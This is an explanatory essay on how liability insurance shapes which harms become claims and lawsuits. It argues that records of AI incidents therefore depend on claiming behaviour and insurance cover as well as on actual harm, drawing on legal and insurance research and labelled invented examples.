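# Liability insurance and how often AI harms are reported and litigated

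## From a harm to an entry in a database

Liability insurance covers compensation that a policyholder, such as a driver, doctor or company, owes to other people. When someone the policyholder has injured demands money, the insurer pays some or all of it. With fire insurance, by contrast, the policyholder collects the payment. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, builds his analysis on the fact that a liability claimant is a third party, whose behavior the policy may still change. If the availability of insurance money leads more injured people to make claims, the number of claims depends partly on who carries insurance, as well as on how many people got hurt.

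That possibility matters for artificial intelligence because nobody has a full count of the harms AI systems cause. Much of the information researchers and regulators have comes from lawsuits, complaints and press reports, which cover harms that somebody has already decided to act on. A lot has to happen before a harm gets that far, as an invented case shows.

### A delayed appointment

Suppose a clinic with four doctors starts using an AI scheduling tool from a small software company. Patients type in their symptoms, and the tool ranks the messages by urgency and offers each patient an appointment. A woman writes that her calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. A nurse would suspect a blood clot and call her in that day. The tool ranks her message with the muscle strains and offers her an appointment nine days later. On the sixth day, part of the clot travels to her lung. She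 survives, but she spends a week in hospital, loses two months' pay and stays short of breath.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps that turn a harm into a legal matter. In *naming*, a person comes to see an experience as an injury. In *blaming*, she attributes the injury to somebody's fault and thinks something could be done about it. In *claiming*, she takes the grievance to whoever she holds responsible and asks for a remedy. A case can stop at any of these steps.

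The woman may struggle with naming because she knows that she had a clot but may not know that the delay harmed her. Nine days is an ordinary wait, and the hospital records the clot but nothing about the booking. Felstiner and his colleagues give the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and for years took it for granted that the job would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became something to seek compensation for only when they stopped taking this for granted. The three scholars suspected that this first step might matter more to the level of disputing in a society than any later decision.

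If she does see the delay as an injury, she may blame herself for not going to the emergency room, blame the receptionist, or blame nobody. AI adds a complication that the 1980 scheme did not have to address. The woman can blame the clinic, and even win compensation for a late diagnosis, without ever learning that software ranked her message. Her claim then never shows up in any count of AI failures, because no one connected it to the tool.

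Then she has to act. She may complain only to her sister; as Felstiner and his colleagues observe, people often voice a grievance to those close to them and never to the party responsible. If she wants a lawyer, she will probably need one who works for a contingency fee, meaning a share of whatever the client recovers (often about a third in the United States) and nothing if the case fails. Such a lawyer has to consider how much the case might recover and from whom. The clinic has malpractice insurance and the software company has almost no money, so the claim goes to the clinic.

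Surveys give some idea of how many injuries never lead to a claim or a lawsuit. James Anderson and three colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, surveyed more than 17,000 adults and followed up roughly 3,000 who had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017. According to Ellen Bublick's review of the study for Jotwell, 26.1% of this group thought somebody else was responsible, 7.1% sought compensation and 2.1% sued. Lawyers turned away 53% of the people who approached them, usually because a suit would cost too much and had little chance of recovering anything. *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991), an earlier RAND study that covered only accidents, found that only 19% of injured people considered a liability claim.

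Anderson's sample includes illnesses that were nobody's fault, so the 2.1% doesn't measure how often victims of wrongdoing sue. Claims are also a poor sample of harms in general because they heavily overrepresent the most serious ones. Among people who blamed somebody else and called their injury or illness extremely serious, 93% sought compensation.

Suppose the woman does claim. The clinic's insurer offers her $300,000, she accepts, and the agreement requires her to keep quiet about it. The insurer files the case under delayed diagnosis. If she sues instead, her complaint goes to a county courthouse and becomes part of the incident data only if somebody reads it, notices the scheduling tool and thinks it worth recording. Incident data here means any collection of recorded AI failures or harms, whether a regulator, a research group, an insurer or a laboratory keeps it.

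The woman's case could also enter a database without her making a claim. A nurse at the clinic might notice that patients with swollen calves keep getting routine appointments and tell a reporter, whose story could then lead to an entry.

### The clinic's policy

The clinic's insurer is involved in several of these steps. The clinic pays a yearly premium, and in return the insurer pays for lawyers and, if the claim succeeds or settles, compensates the patient. Buyers often have little choice about taking out insurance. According to TMLT (2025), a Texas malpractice insurer, the law does not require physicians to carry cover, but hospitals, employers and health plans do. Parsons notes that British law makes liability insurance compulsory for motorists and employers.

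Legal defence is a large part of what the buyer gets. TMLT pays to defend its doctors even when a claim has no merit. NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators, reports that malpractice insurers spend heavily on investigating and fighting claims over bad outcomes that negligence did not cause.

Insurers usually want to control the defence they pay for. MedPro's *Occurrence or Claims-made Malpractice Coverage*, a guide for doctors from another malpractice insurer, advises them to check the consent provision, which determines whether the insurer may settle a case without the doctor's agreement. The insurer's control can also work against a doctor who would rather settle. The Hospitalist's *When You and Your Malpractice Insurer Disagree on Your Case* describes a Dr. D whose insurer sent his case to trial after a committee decided against settling. The plaintiff had offered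 to take $1 million, and then $750,000 on the first day of the trial. The jury awarded more than $4 million, and Dr. D had only $2 million of available cover. The committee's decision also matters for counting incidents, because it determined whether the case would end in a private agreement or in open court.

The $2 million was Dr. D's policy limit, the most an insurer must pay. Malpractice policies usually have two limits. Medical Economics (2025) gives the example of $1 million for any single claim and $3 million for all claims in the policy period, and adds that under some policies the lawyers' bills come out of the same sum, which leaves less for the patient. The doctor personally owes anything above the limit, as The Hospitalist explains elsewhere, but few plaintiffs pursue that money. *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds* (Siegelman and Parchomovsky, 2020) reports that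 American injury plaintiffs typically ask for no more than the defendant's insurance covers and rarely reach the defendant's own assets, which lawyers call "blood money".

Many other kinds of insurance have a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. Parsons, who writes mainly about Britain, says that liability policies rarely have one. The reason is again to protect the third party. If the clinic had to pay the first $50,000 and could not, the patient would not receive that money.

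Policies also differ in which year's insurance covers a harm. An occurrence policy covers harms that happen during its term, however late the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers claims reported during its term, provided that the harm happened on or after an agreed retroactive date. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Types of Medical Malpractice Insurance Policies* (2008) gives the example of an accident on July 1, 2002. The physician learned of a possible claim on July 1, 2004, and told the insurer, and the patient sued on July 1, 2008. An occurrence policy for 2002 would cover this. So would a claims-made policy for 2004, if it accepts notice of a possible claim, or one for 2008, if it counts only a demand for money from the injured person. Both claims-made policies would need a retroactive date no later than the day of the accident. A doctor who lets a claims-made policy lapse has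 to buy "tail" cover to stay insured for earlier harms that nobody has reported yet.

So an insurer may record the same accident under 2002, 2004 or 2008, depending on the wording of a contract. The number of claims in a year can therefore differ from the number of harms, even if every injured person eventually claims. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries, uses the standard term "incurred but not reported" for harms that have not yet led to a claim, and insurers set money aside for them. Tallies of AI incidents also miss recent cases, so a low count for the latest year may only mean that people have not yet reported the harms.

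### How many claims and how large

Insurers separate claim frequency from claim severity, though public discussion tends to conflate them. Frequency is the number of claims divided by exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced them, such as cars on the road for a year or bookings made through a scheduling tool. Severity is the average amount paid per claim. In Werner and Modlin's example, 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 units of exposure give a frequency of 5%. If those claims cost $300 million in total, the severity is $3,000. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the average cost per unit of exposure, $150.

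If the frequency halves and the severity doubles, the cost is still $150 and the premium need not change, even though half as many people have claimed. Premiums can also climb steeply because juries award more per case, while the number of cases stays the same. A rise in the price of insurance against some risk is therefore weak evidence that incidents have become more common. Counts of AI failures depend on frequency, and severity affects them mainly because a large expected payment may persuade a lawyer to take the case.

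### The arithmetic of a record

The woman's path through the clinic, the lawyer and the insurer can be written as one line of arithmetic:

**recorded incidents = harms × claiming rate × share of claims recorded + incidents recorded without any claim**

The claiming rate is the share of actual harms that lead to a claim, meaning a demand for compensation made to the alleged wrongdoer or its insurer, whether or not a lawsuit follows. One harm can produce several claims. The NAIC's model law on malpractice reporting uses the term "companion claims" for separate claims against different providers over the same incident. The woman might claim against the doctor, the clinic and the software company, and counting each claim as an incident would record her one clot as three. The claiming rate here counts her once. The formula also assumes that every recorded claim reflects a real harm, but a mistaken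 or fraudulent claim adds an entry to the record without adding a harm.

Take a region with many such clinics and suppose the following figures, all of them invented.

| | Harms | Claiming rate | Claims | Share of claims recorded | Recorded without a claim | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 50% | 5 | 15 |
| Year 2 | 800 | 5% | 40 | 50% | 5 | 25 |
| Year 3 | 800 | 5% | 40 | 25% | 5 | 15 |

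Between Year 1 and Year 2, harm falls by a fifth but the number of recorded entries rises by two thirds, so anyone who sees only the last column will conclude that the tools are getting worse. In Year 3, insurers settle more cases quietly, and the number of entries falls back to fifteen, the same as in Year 1, although patients are claiming at two and a half times the old rate.

Real records sometimes move differently from the thing they seem to measure. Kharkavets and Porfilio (2026), in *Tackling the Threat of Legal System Abuse*, compare American motor claims with federal lawsuits over motor accidents. From 1994 to 2008 both fell, with the suits dropping from roughly 5,800 to around 4,000. From 2014 to 2023 claim frequency kept falling while the suits climbed back above 6,000, so a researcher judging road safety by those filings would have got the direction wrong. Kharkavets and Porfilio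 were writing in the insurance trade press against what they call legal system abuse, and federal courts hear only a small part of American motor cases, so the figures illustrate the divergence better than they explain it. *The Justice Gap*, from APIL, a British association of lawyers who act for injured people, describes the opposite pattern, with more people suffering work-related injuries or illnesses and far fewer claims. APIL's members also have an interest, in their case in more claims being made. Felstiner and his colleagues had warned in a footnote that litigation rates, like crime rates, can be "produced" and manipulated.

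Insurance could change any term in the formula, perhaps even the number of harms, since a clinic that knows its insurer will pay might check the tool's rankings less often. Estimating how often AI systems fail requires separate answers to two questions. The first is whether liability insurance raises the claiming rate, so that the same thousand harms bring, say, forty claims instead of twenty. The second is whether the extra claims reach the data or end in private settlements. If all twenty extra claims were settled privately, the record would not change even though the claiming rate had doubled.

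## Why a defendant who can pay attracts claims

The reasoning behind the idea that insurance raises the claiming rate is short enough to write out in full.

Premise 1: Making a claim costs money.

Premise 2: Injured people, and the contingency-fee lawyers who choose among their cases, weigh that cost against what they can expect to collect.

Premise 3: Liability insurance increases what they can collect.

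Conclusion: Liability insurance leads to more claims.

Defendants who can pay attract more claims even when nobody is greedy or dishonest. Siegelman and Parchomovsky quote the legal scholar Leslie Levin on people who want to sue their former lawyers for malpractice. Many lawyers who practise alone or in very small firms carry no malpractice insurance. Experienced malpractice specialists will almost never sue an uninsured lawyer, however strong the case, because the lawyer couldn't pay the judgment and the specialists would earn no fee.

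Siegelman and Parchomovsky also give a numerical example. A plaintiff accuses a man of causing $100,000 of harm, and he owns $10,000. A lawsuit would cost each side $5,000, and she has a 10% chance of winning. Since he has to pay his own lawyer, only $5,000 would be left for her if she won. Her expected recovery is 10% of $5,000, or $500, and the suit costs her $5,000, so on average she loses $4,500. If the accident and the evidence were the same but he had a policy that covered the whole award and his defence costs, her expected recovery would be 10% of $100,000, or $10,000, and on average she would gain $5,000.

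In general, a suit is worth the chance of winning multiplied by the collectible amount, minus the plaintiff's costs. The collectible amount is the smaller of the award and the money available to pay it. The table extends the example to some other defendants. It assumes that a plaintiff who finds an insurance policy leaves the man's own savings alone, as American injury lawyers usually do.

| Defendant | Collectible if she wins | Value of the suit | Chance of winning needed to break even |
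|---|---|---|---|
| Owns $10,000, no insurance | $5,000 | −$4,500 | 100% |
| Owns $10,000, $50,000 policy that also has to pay for his defence | $45,000 | −$500 | 11% |
| Owns $10,000, $50,000 policy with defence costs on top | $50,000 | $0 | 10% |
| Owns $10,000, full cover | $100,000 | $5,000 | 5% |
| Owns $1 million, no insurance | $100,000 | $5,000 | 5% |
| Owns $1 million, full cover | $100,000 | $5,000 | 5% |

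Insurance does not change the value of a suit against the millionaire, who could have paid the $100,000 anyway. Parsons likewise writes that claimants are after the money a policy represents. He borrows another insurance scholar's phrase for this, the "magnetic effect of money".

The example overstates how much insurance attracts claims because it treats the plaintiff and her lawyer as one person. A lawyer who pays the $5,000 herself in return for a third of the winnings can expect only $3,333 from suing the fully insured defendant, so she should turn the case down. She would need a 15% chance of winning to break even. Contingency fees therefore screen out some weak suits that would be profitable if one person paid the costs and kept all the winnings.

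### The judgment-proof defendant

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he has too little money to pay for the harm he has caused. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, counts liability insurance as part of a person's ability to pay, so someone with no savings but a large policy is not judgment-proof. He mainly argues that people who cannot lose more than they own have too little reason to prevent accidents and take up risky activities too often.

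Suppose a company worth $10,000 could spend $2,000 on a safety check that removes a 5% chance of a $100,000 injury. The check would prevent $5,000 of expected harm, but it would save the company only 5% of $10,000, or $500, so the company skips it. Its lack of money discourages lawyers from suing it and also weakens its reason to take care. Harm could then be most common among uninsured small firms even though they face the fewest claims, and anyone judging safety by claim counts would wrongly rank them as the safest.

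### Where claimants fit among the hazards

Economists use the term moral hazard when a policyholder, such as a driver or a company, takes less care because an insurer will pay. Parsons calls this policyholder hazard and adds three others. Claimant hazard is what injured people, or people pretending to be injured, do because insurance money is available. Jurisprudential hazard is the possibility that judges and legislators extend liability because they expect an insurer to bear the cost. Underwriting hazard is the possibility that an insurer's staff accept bad risks because the claims could take 40 years to arrive, after the staff have retired.

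Claimant response is a neutral name for extra or redirected claims that people make because insurance money is available. It corresponds to what Siegelman and Parchomovsky call third-party moral hazard and to Parsons's claimant hazard, which also includes outright fraud and collusion between the claimant and the policyholder.

The other hazards can also raise the number of claims. Policyholder hazard increases the number of injuries, and jurisprudential hazard lets people sue over injuries that previously gave them no claim. Parsons's example of the second is a 1962 British law that let husbands and wives sue each other for negligence. Parliament passed it on the understanding that a motor or personal liability insurer would usually pay. The law made it possible to claim for road crashes in which one spouse injured the other, although driving was no more dangerous than before.

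Insurance might also lead other people to prevent harm. Baharad (2025), in *Deterrence by Insurance*, argues that third parties sometimes act to offset the carelessness of insured people. A patient who suspects that a well-insured clinic has become careless might call to check her appointment. Such precautions would reduce injuries and therefore claims.

### More, weaker, redirected and larger claims

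People who say that insurance "encourages litigation" may mean any of four effects, which would change a count of failures in different ways.

Insurance may lead to more claims because people with real injuries who would otherwise have given up find a lawyer. The record then includes more of the harm that was already occurring.

Liability insurance may also bring weaker claims. In the example, full cover lowers the chance of winning that a plaintiff needs for a claim to be worth bringing from 100% to 5%, and claims with a 5% chance will include many without merit. Parsons points to American "strike suits", in which claimants, often law firms, buy small parcels of shares in a failing company and sue its directors, expecting the directors' insurers to pay because a defence would cost more. He thinks buying the shares would make no sense without the insurance, except perhaps for genuine managers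 of recovery funds.

Some claims only move from one defendant to another. Parsons notes that workers who must accept a fixed insurance scheme and cannot sue their employer tend to bring more claims against the manufacturers of the equipment that hurt them. The number of injuries stays the same, but a researcher who looked only at product claims would wrongly conclude that the machines were becoming more dangerous. The invented clinic patient's claim moved similarly, from a software company with almost no money to a clinic with malpractice cover.

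Finally, awards may get larger. This would not change the number of claims at first, but lawyers who expect larger awards will accept cases they used to refuse. Insurance raises the maximum a plaintiff can collect, but it is less clear whether juries also award more because they think the defendant can afford it.

### What juries do with a deep pocket

A deep pocket is a defendant, or a defendant's insurer, that can pay a large award. There is a good deal of evidence that companies do worse than individuals in front of juries. Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026) review the research, including a 1989 experiment by Valerie Hans and David Ermann in which participants awarded a plaintiff more when the defendant was a corporation and expected the corporation to have more insurance. This is consistent with the idea that jurors award more when a defendant can pay more, but corporations differ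 from individuals in ways other than wealth, and those differences may also have affected the awards.

In *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries*, MacCoun separated the effect of a defendant's wealth from the effect of being a corporation. With support from RAND, he gave 256 people on jury duty in Ventura County, California, six written injury cases each. The defendant was a poor individual, a rich individual or a corporation with the same assets as the rich individual. Jurors rated their confidence that the defendant was liable on a 14-point scale. Poor individuals averaged 8.90 and rich ones 8.99, a difference that was not statistically significant, while corporations averaged 9.59. The strength of the evidence had a much larger effect, raising the average from 6.97 when fault was ambiguous to 11.34 when it was clear.

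His second experiment, with 209 people, used a single case about a worker who became ill after landscaping the defendant's land. When the land was for the defendant's own use, the average award, counting jurors who awarded nothing, was $142,052 against the corporation and $85,000 against the rich individual. When the individual was developing the land commercially, the average award against him rose to $124,306 and the gap closed. Again, the rich individual did not fare significantly worse than the poor one. MacCoun concluded that jurors are biased against businesses or expect more of them, and that wealth itself has little effect.

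MacCoun's experiment has two limitations. His jurors filled in questionnaires alone and never deliberated together. They also thought that even the poor defendant probably had insurance, though they thought the other defendants were more likely to have it, so the experiment tests the effect of wealth better than the effect of insurance. *Twelve Merry Men?* (Lee and Waters, 2009) finds that results in the wider literature differ by method. Experiments tend to suggest that the "Robin Hood jury" is a myth, while records of real verdicts tend to show that the defendant's identity matters. MacCoun's result could reconcile these findings, because identity can matter in real verdicts without wealth being the reason.

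MacCoun says that deep pockets might still influence injured people's decisions to sue and lawyers' choice of cases. He found little direct evidence about lawyers, and he considered the claimant results of RAND's 1991 injury survey inconsistent. Even a lawyer who believes juries are perfectly fair can prefer insured defendants, because a verdict is worth nothing if the defendant cannot pay it.

### Is an insurer an easier target?

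Premise 3 is about ability to pay, but most claims settle, and a settlement also depends on willingness to pay. In the example, an insurer that fights will spend $5,000 on the defence and face a 10% chance of paying $100,000, an average cost of $15,000, so it gains by settling for anything less. The uninsured man who fights spends $5,000 and has a 10% chance of losing his other $5,000, an average cost of $5,500, so it isn't worth it for him to settle for more than that.

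For a completely groundless claim, the same calculation gives $5,000, the cost of a defence, for both defendants. Insurance adds to the nuisance value of such a claim only if insurers give in more easily than individuals would, and they might give in less easily.

Siegelman and Parchomovsky collect reasons on both sides. Some American laws penalize insurers that wrongly refuse to pay, which pushes them toward paying doubtful claims. People may also feel fewer scruples about taking money from an insurance company than from a person. An insurer's head of claims told the legal scholars Tom Baker and Sean Griffith in an interview that it was easier to get money out of an insurer than out of the insured, because the money is a third party's. An uninsured defendant, who might lose everything, would presumably fight harder.

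On the other hand, an insurer handles thousands of claims and can spot suspicious patterns that a single defendant would miss. It also expects future claims, so it has a financial reason to avoid a reputation for paying groundless ones. Insurers that cover ransom payments are an extreme case. According to the economist Anja Shortland's research, they bargain harder than individuals do because a generous ransom encourages more kidnapping. Siegelman and Parchomovsky take no position on which tendency is stronger overall. Malpractice insurers spend heavily on defence, which suggests that, in medicine at least, a weak claim against an insured doctor is not an easy way to make money.

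Premise 2 also has a gap, because claimants can respond only to insurance they know about or guess at. Where the law makes cover compulsory, as it does for British motorists, claimants can easily guess that a defendant is insured. Directors' insurance is harder to see from outside, although New York requires companies to disclose their premiums, which lets researchers test the effect. If people simply assume that any business has insurance, a company that buys its first policy won't receive many more complaints. The policy will matter later, when a lawyer finds out about it and has to decide whether to continue with the claim.

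Parsons cites a 1978 official British inquiry, which estimated that 88% of injury claims were against insured defendants. As he says, this doesn't by itself prove that insurance attracts claims. Motorists and employers injure many people and are also required to insure.

### Rich laboratories and small companies

The table implies that insurance should affect AI companies very unevenly. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which of them could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions, could almost certainly pay. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. Trout could not determine whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay, because that would depend on whether their investors put in more money after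 such a loss. Trout works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, and the financial figures date from mid-2025, so they may be out of date.

But a $20 billion judgment would follow a catastrophe, and most claims in any record are far smaller. By Trout's figures, Cohere's revenue was running at about $100 million a year, and it could pay a $300,000 injury claim without insurance. For harms of that size, insurance should make almost no difference to who sues a leading laboratory. Baker and Griffith, whom Siegelman and Parchomovsky quote, similarly say of directors' liability insurance that a company with plenty of money and too little insurance might be as attractive a target as one with enough insurance.

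Small companies that build products on a laboratory's model are in the same position as the man with $10,000. If the scheduling company in the clinic example bought a $1 million policy, the patient's lawyer would have a reason to sue it alongside the clinic, and the court papers would then mention the AI tool. The patient's injury would be recorded as an AI failure only because the company had bought insurance. A policy that excluded losses involving AI would not give the lawyer that reason, so whether such injuries are recorded as AI failures depends heavily on what cover these companies hold.

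Insurance for small companies that build apps on AI models might even reduce claims against the laboratories that develop the models. Some American states apply joint and several liability, a rule that can make one defendant pay an entire award even though others shared the fault. If the app maker has no money, a lawyer has a strong reason to look for fault in the model, because its developer can pay. If the app maker has good insurance, the lawyer may not bother. A laboratory could then face fewer claims as its customers took out policies, even though its models failed as often as before. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, and it depends on lawyers preferring the simpler case when either defendant could pay.

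### Whether the extra suits are deserved

Words like "hazard" make additional claims sound harmful. Siegelman and Parchomovsky attribute this partly to the standard economic models of liability insurance, which assume that everyone with a valid claim sues and nobody else does. If that were true, any extra suit that insurance produced would have to be without merit.

They reject the assumption because suing is expensive, courts make mistakes and many people dislike complaining, and the RAND surveys support these reasons. They cite a study of 1,047 hospital patients, of whom 185 suffered at least one serious adverse event and only 13 made any claim. Not every adverse event is somebody's fault, but the gap is so wide that many good claims are probably never made. Insurance that leads victims to bring some of them serves the purpose of liability law. Shavell (2005) lists helping victims obtain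 compensation by suing among the reasons for requiring people to hold assets or insurance. Parsons doesn't think a victim's preference for a defendant who can pay should be called moral hazard at all.

Siegelman and Parchomovsky's use of the term "third-party moral hazard" changed along with their argument. Their 2020 draft used it only for undeserved suits. The published version, *Third-Party Moral Hazard and the Problem of Insurance Externalities* (Parchomovsky and Siegelman 2022), presents insurance as an opportunity both to extract money and to recover losses that people could not otherwise recover.

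So the net effect on society could be good or bad, depending on the mix of suits and what each kind costs. Under MacCoun's test, which seems sensible, choosing a defendant who can pay is acceptable, and the clear abuse is pursuing one when the evidence of fault is dubious.

That test is harder to apply to AI than to a car crash, because a deserved claim can still be weak in court. The 10% chance in the worked example could mean that nine out of ten such accusations are false, or that most are true but hard to prove. A patient whose message a ranking tool placed too low may be right about what happened and still have poor odds if the only evidence is in the software company's logs and the company has since updated the tool. Insurance would make her suit worth trying, and her claim would be a correct entry in the record even if she lost.

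## More claims or more harm: how to tell them apart

The Pearson Commission, an official inquiry that reported in 1978, estimated that 88% of British injury claims were against insured defendants. Parsons adds that those claims made up 94% of the total value, and that most of the rest were against self-insurers, organisations that pay claims out of their own funds. So hardly anybody claimed against a person with neither insurance nor a large budget. Parsons also cites American research finding that liability insurers make 93.5% of the payments in tort cases, which are civil cases about wrongful harm.

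These figures can't show whether insurance attracts many claims or none, because they leave out the share of injuries that insured people cause. If insured people cause 88% of injuries, their victims claim as often as other victims. If they cause only half, their victims claim about seven times as often, and if they cause 95%, less than half as often.

The true share is probably high, since motorists and employers injure many people. Parsons thinks it unlikely that this explains the whole pattern, but the figures can't rule it out. Compulsory insurance makes the comparison harder still, because nearly every British driver has a policy, and the few who don't are breaking the law and may well drive differently.

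The gap between 88% and 94% doesn't show whether there were more claims or more harm either. It implies that the average claim against an insured defendant was worth about twice as much as the average of the other claims. Insurance may have raised the payments, or the activities that people have to insure, such as driving, may cause worse injuries.

*Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods* (2026) finds that corporate defendants have become more common in the American court cases it studies. It offers two possible explanations. Plaintiffs may be going after companies that can pay, or the disputes that reach court may increasingly be those with more at stake and higher policy limits.

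### Three explanations for the same correlation

Siegelman and Parchomovsky list three reasons why defendants with more insurance might face more claims.

Moral hazard means that insurance leads people to cause more harm. Adverse selection means that riskier people, who expect more claims, buy more insurance, but the insurance doesn't change how they behave. Claimant response means that people make more claims for the same amount of harm.

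The differences matter a great deal for a count of AI failures. Suppose, using invented figures, that two equally large groups of companies sell AI scheduling tools to clinics. Neither group has insurance in Year 1, and one buys it before Year 2. The uninsured group's tools harm 1,000 patients a year, 20 of whom file claims, and courts dismiss 40% of those claims. In Year 2 the insured group faces 40 claims. Each of the last three rows of the table would account for those 40 claims.

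| | Harms, Year 1 | Harms, Year 2 | Claims, Year 1 | Claims, Year 2 | Claiming rate, Year 2 | Share dismissed, Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured group | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 40% |
| Insured group, moral hazard | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 2% | 40% or lower |
| Insured group, adverse selection | 2,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 2% | 40% or lower |
| Insured group, claimant response | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 4% | Higher if the extra claims are weak |

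A researcher who has only the Year 2 claims can't tell which of the three explanations is correct. Adding the Year 1 claims would identify adverse selection, because in that case the companies already faced 40 claims before buying insurance. It would not separate moral hazard from claimant response, since claims double after the purchase in both cases. Separating those two requires a count of harms that doesn't rely on claims.

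When nobody can count the harms, the dismissal rate is a partial substitute. If insurance makes companies careless, or careless companies buy insurance, more of the people who sue have been wronged, and the dismissal rate should stay level or fall. If insurance makes weak claims worth bringing, the rate should rise. But claimant response can also bring strong claims. A patient with excellent evidence against a company with no money may sue only once it has a policy, and claims like hers would leave the rate unchanged or lower it. A rise in the dismissal rate is therefore evidence for claimant response, but a flat rate is only weak evidence against it.

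The explanations can all be true at once. The standard test for adverse selection, which Siegelman and Parchomovsky describe, is whether there is a positive correlation between how much cover people buy and their risk of loss. Moral hazard and claimant response also produce that correlation.

### Company directors as a test case

Parsons thinks insurance that the law does not require is the better place to look for a claimant response, and uses directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance as his example. D&O insurance pays when shareholders or others sue the people who run a company.

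One episode he recounts clearly shows claimants responding to the availability of insurance. In the early 1980s, some American banks that had lost money on careless lending fired the employees who had approved the loans and then sued them, so that D&O insurance would cover the losses. The loans had already gone bad, and no insurer would have covered a bank directly against them. Insurers responded by excluding suits between people insured under the same policy. The episode doesn't show that insurance prompts many ordinary shareholder suits.

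The effect of directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance has been hard to measure because there are few uninsured companies to compare with. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) reports that nearly all public companies in the United States buy D&O insurance, and that the premiums and limits are not public. Several researchers have therefore studied Canada, where companies had to disclose their cover.

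Core (2000), in *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium*, found that insurers charged more to companies with weak governance, meaning that shareholders had little control over the managers. He started with 246 Canadian companies from the early 1990s and excluded the 84 without D&O insurance and some others, leaving 110. Premiums were higher where insiders controlled more of the votes but owned less of the company, where fewer directors came from outside, and where the chief executive had appointed more of those outsiders. This held after Core accounted for size, financial performance and whether the company's shares also traded in the United States.

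A badly run company may pay more for each dollar of cover and may also buy a higher limit, and Core's estimates add the two effects together. As a check, he looked at chief executives' pay. Companies whose premiums were high for their business risk also paid their chief executives more than he would have expected, which fits the idea that insurers had spotted weak oversight.

Insurers are well placed to spot it. Core describes an application that covers past lawsuits, business plans, ownership and the directors' biographies, followed by background checks and sometimes interviews. Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people in the D&O business between late 2004 and early 2006, including 21 underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price. Underwriters put great weight on a company's "culture" and "character", which no public dataset records.

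That makes it hard to isolate claimant response by statistical adjustment. A researcher can compare companies of the same size, industry and board structure, but if one pays twice the premium, the underwriter may have met its chief executive and disliked what he heard. Later suits against that company might be a response to its insurance or to the chief executive.

Core's result is good evidence that the price of insurance and the risk of misconduct are correlated before anyone sues. He studied prices and did not test whether the insurance itself drew suits. An insurer that expected lawyers to target holders of large policies would also raise its premiums to cover those suits.

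### Insured companies and later suits

Gillan and Panasian (2015), in *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance*, found that shareholders were more likely to sue Canadian companies that had D&O insurance, and that the likelihood rose with the amount of cover. Part of this could reflect size, since large companies face more suits anyway. They therefore also examined "excess" cover, the amount beyond what a company's characteristics would predict, and found that shareholders were more likely to sue companies with more of it. Shareholders were also more likely to sue companies they had sued before and companies listed in the United States.

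Gillan and Panasian lean toward two explanations: managers who expect trouble may buy more cover, or managers may behave worse once they have it. Siegelman and Parchomovsky object that the article never considers how claimants respond to the insurance. The Canadian setting strengthens their objection, because Core took his insurance figures from the statements that companies send to shareholders, and a lawyer deciding whom to sue could have read them too.

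Other Canadian research complicates the idea that managers buy insurance because they see a suit coming. Boyer (2007), in *Three Insights From the Canadian D & O Insurance Market*, found that the best predictor of whether a company buys cover in a given year is whether it did so the year before. He infers that managers seldom reconsider the decision. If so, few purchases are responses to new warning signs. Companies that buy cover could still have differed all along from those that don't. In *The Demand for Directors' and Officers' Insurance in Canada*, which covers 1993 to 1999, larger companies were more likely to buy cover and financially strong ones less likely. Shareholders in a struggling company have more losses to sue over, whether or not the company is insured.

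Lawsuits can also raise premiums. Donelson and Yust (2019), in *Insurers and Lenders as Monitors During Securities Litigation*, found that insurers raise a company's premium while a suit is pending, and almost only in cases that eventually settle. A researcher who compared premiums and suits from the same year would therefore mistake some effects of litigation for its causes.

A rise in suits over time also doesn't show whether harm increased or only claims did. Siegelman and Parchomovsky describe research by the legal scholar Mark West on a surge of Japanese shareholder suits in the 1990s. West attributed it largely to insurance and suspected that insured directors had become less careful. But the surge could also have happened if directors were as careful as before and shareholders sued more because they noticed the insurance.

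### New York's disclosure rule

The most informative D&O study avoids comparing insured companies with uninsured ones. Only New York requires companies incorporated in the state to tell shareholders what they pay for D&O insurance. The New York State Senate's *Insurance for indemnification of directors and officers* requires them to disclose the insurer's name, the contract's date and cost, the positions insured and any sums paid out. They do not have to disclose the policy limit, so a lawyer has to guess it from the cost.

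Donelson, Hopkins and Yust (2018), in *The cost of disclosure regulation*, obtained a private database of premiums for companies inside and outside New York. They examined securities class actions, in which investors sue together, often after a fall in the share price, from 1998 to 2010. Their reasoning amounts to a subtraction:

**link between premiums and suits outside New York = adverse selection + moral hazard + whatever lawyers can find out anyway**

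**link between premiums and suits in New York = all of the above + the effect of published premiums**

Badly run companies should pay high premiums and attract suits in every state. If the link between premiums and suits is stronger in New York, the reason must be that lawyers can see the premiums, unless New York companies are unusual in some relevant way. This reasoning would hold even if New York companies faced more suits in general, because the comparison concerns how steeply suits rise with premiums.

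The link was stronger in New York. *The Cost of Disclosure Regulation*, the three researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), reports that dismissed cases accounted for the entire link, which came mainly from companies with the highest litigation risk and costs. The few suits that survived brought larger settlements, which offset the extra dismissals. Choosing such targets may have been sensible for a law firm working on contingency fees.

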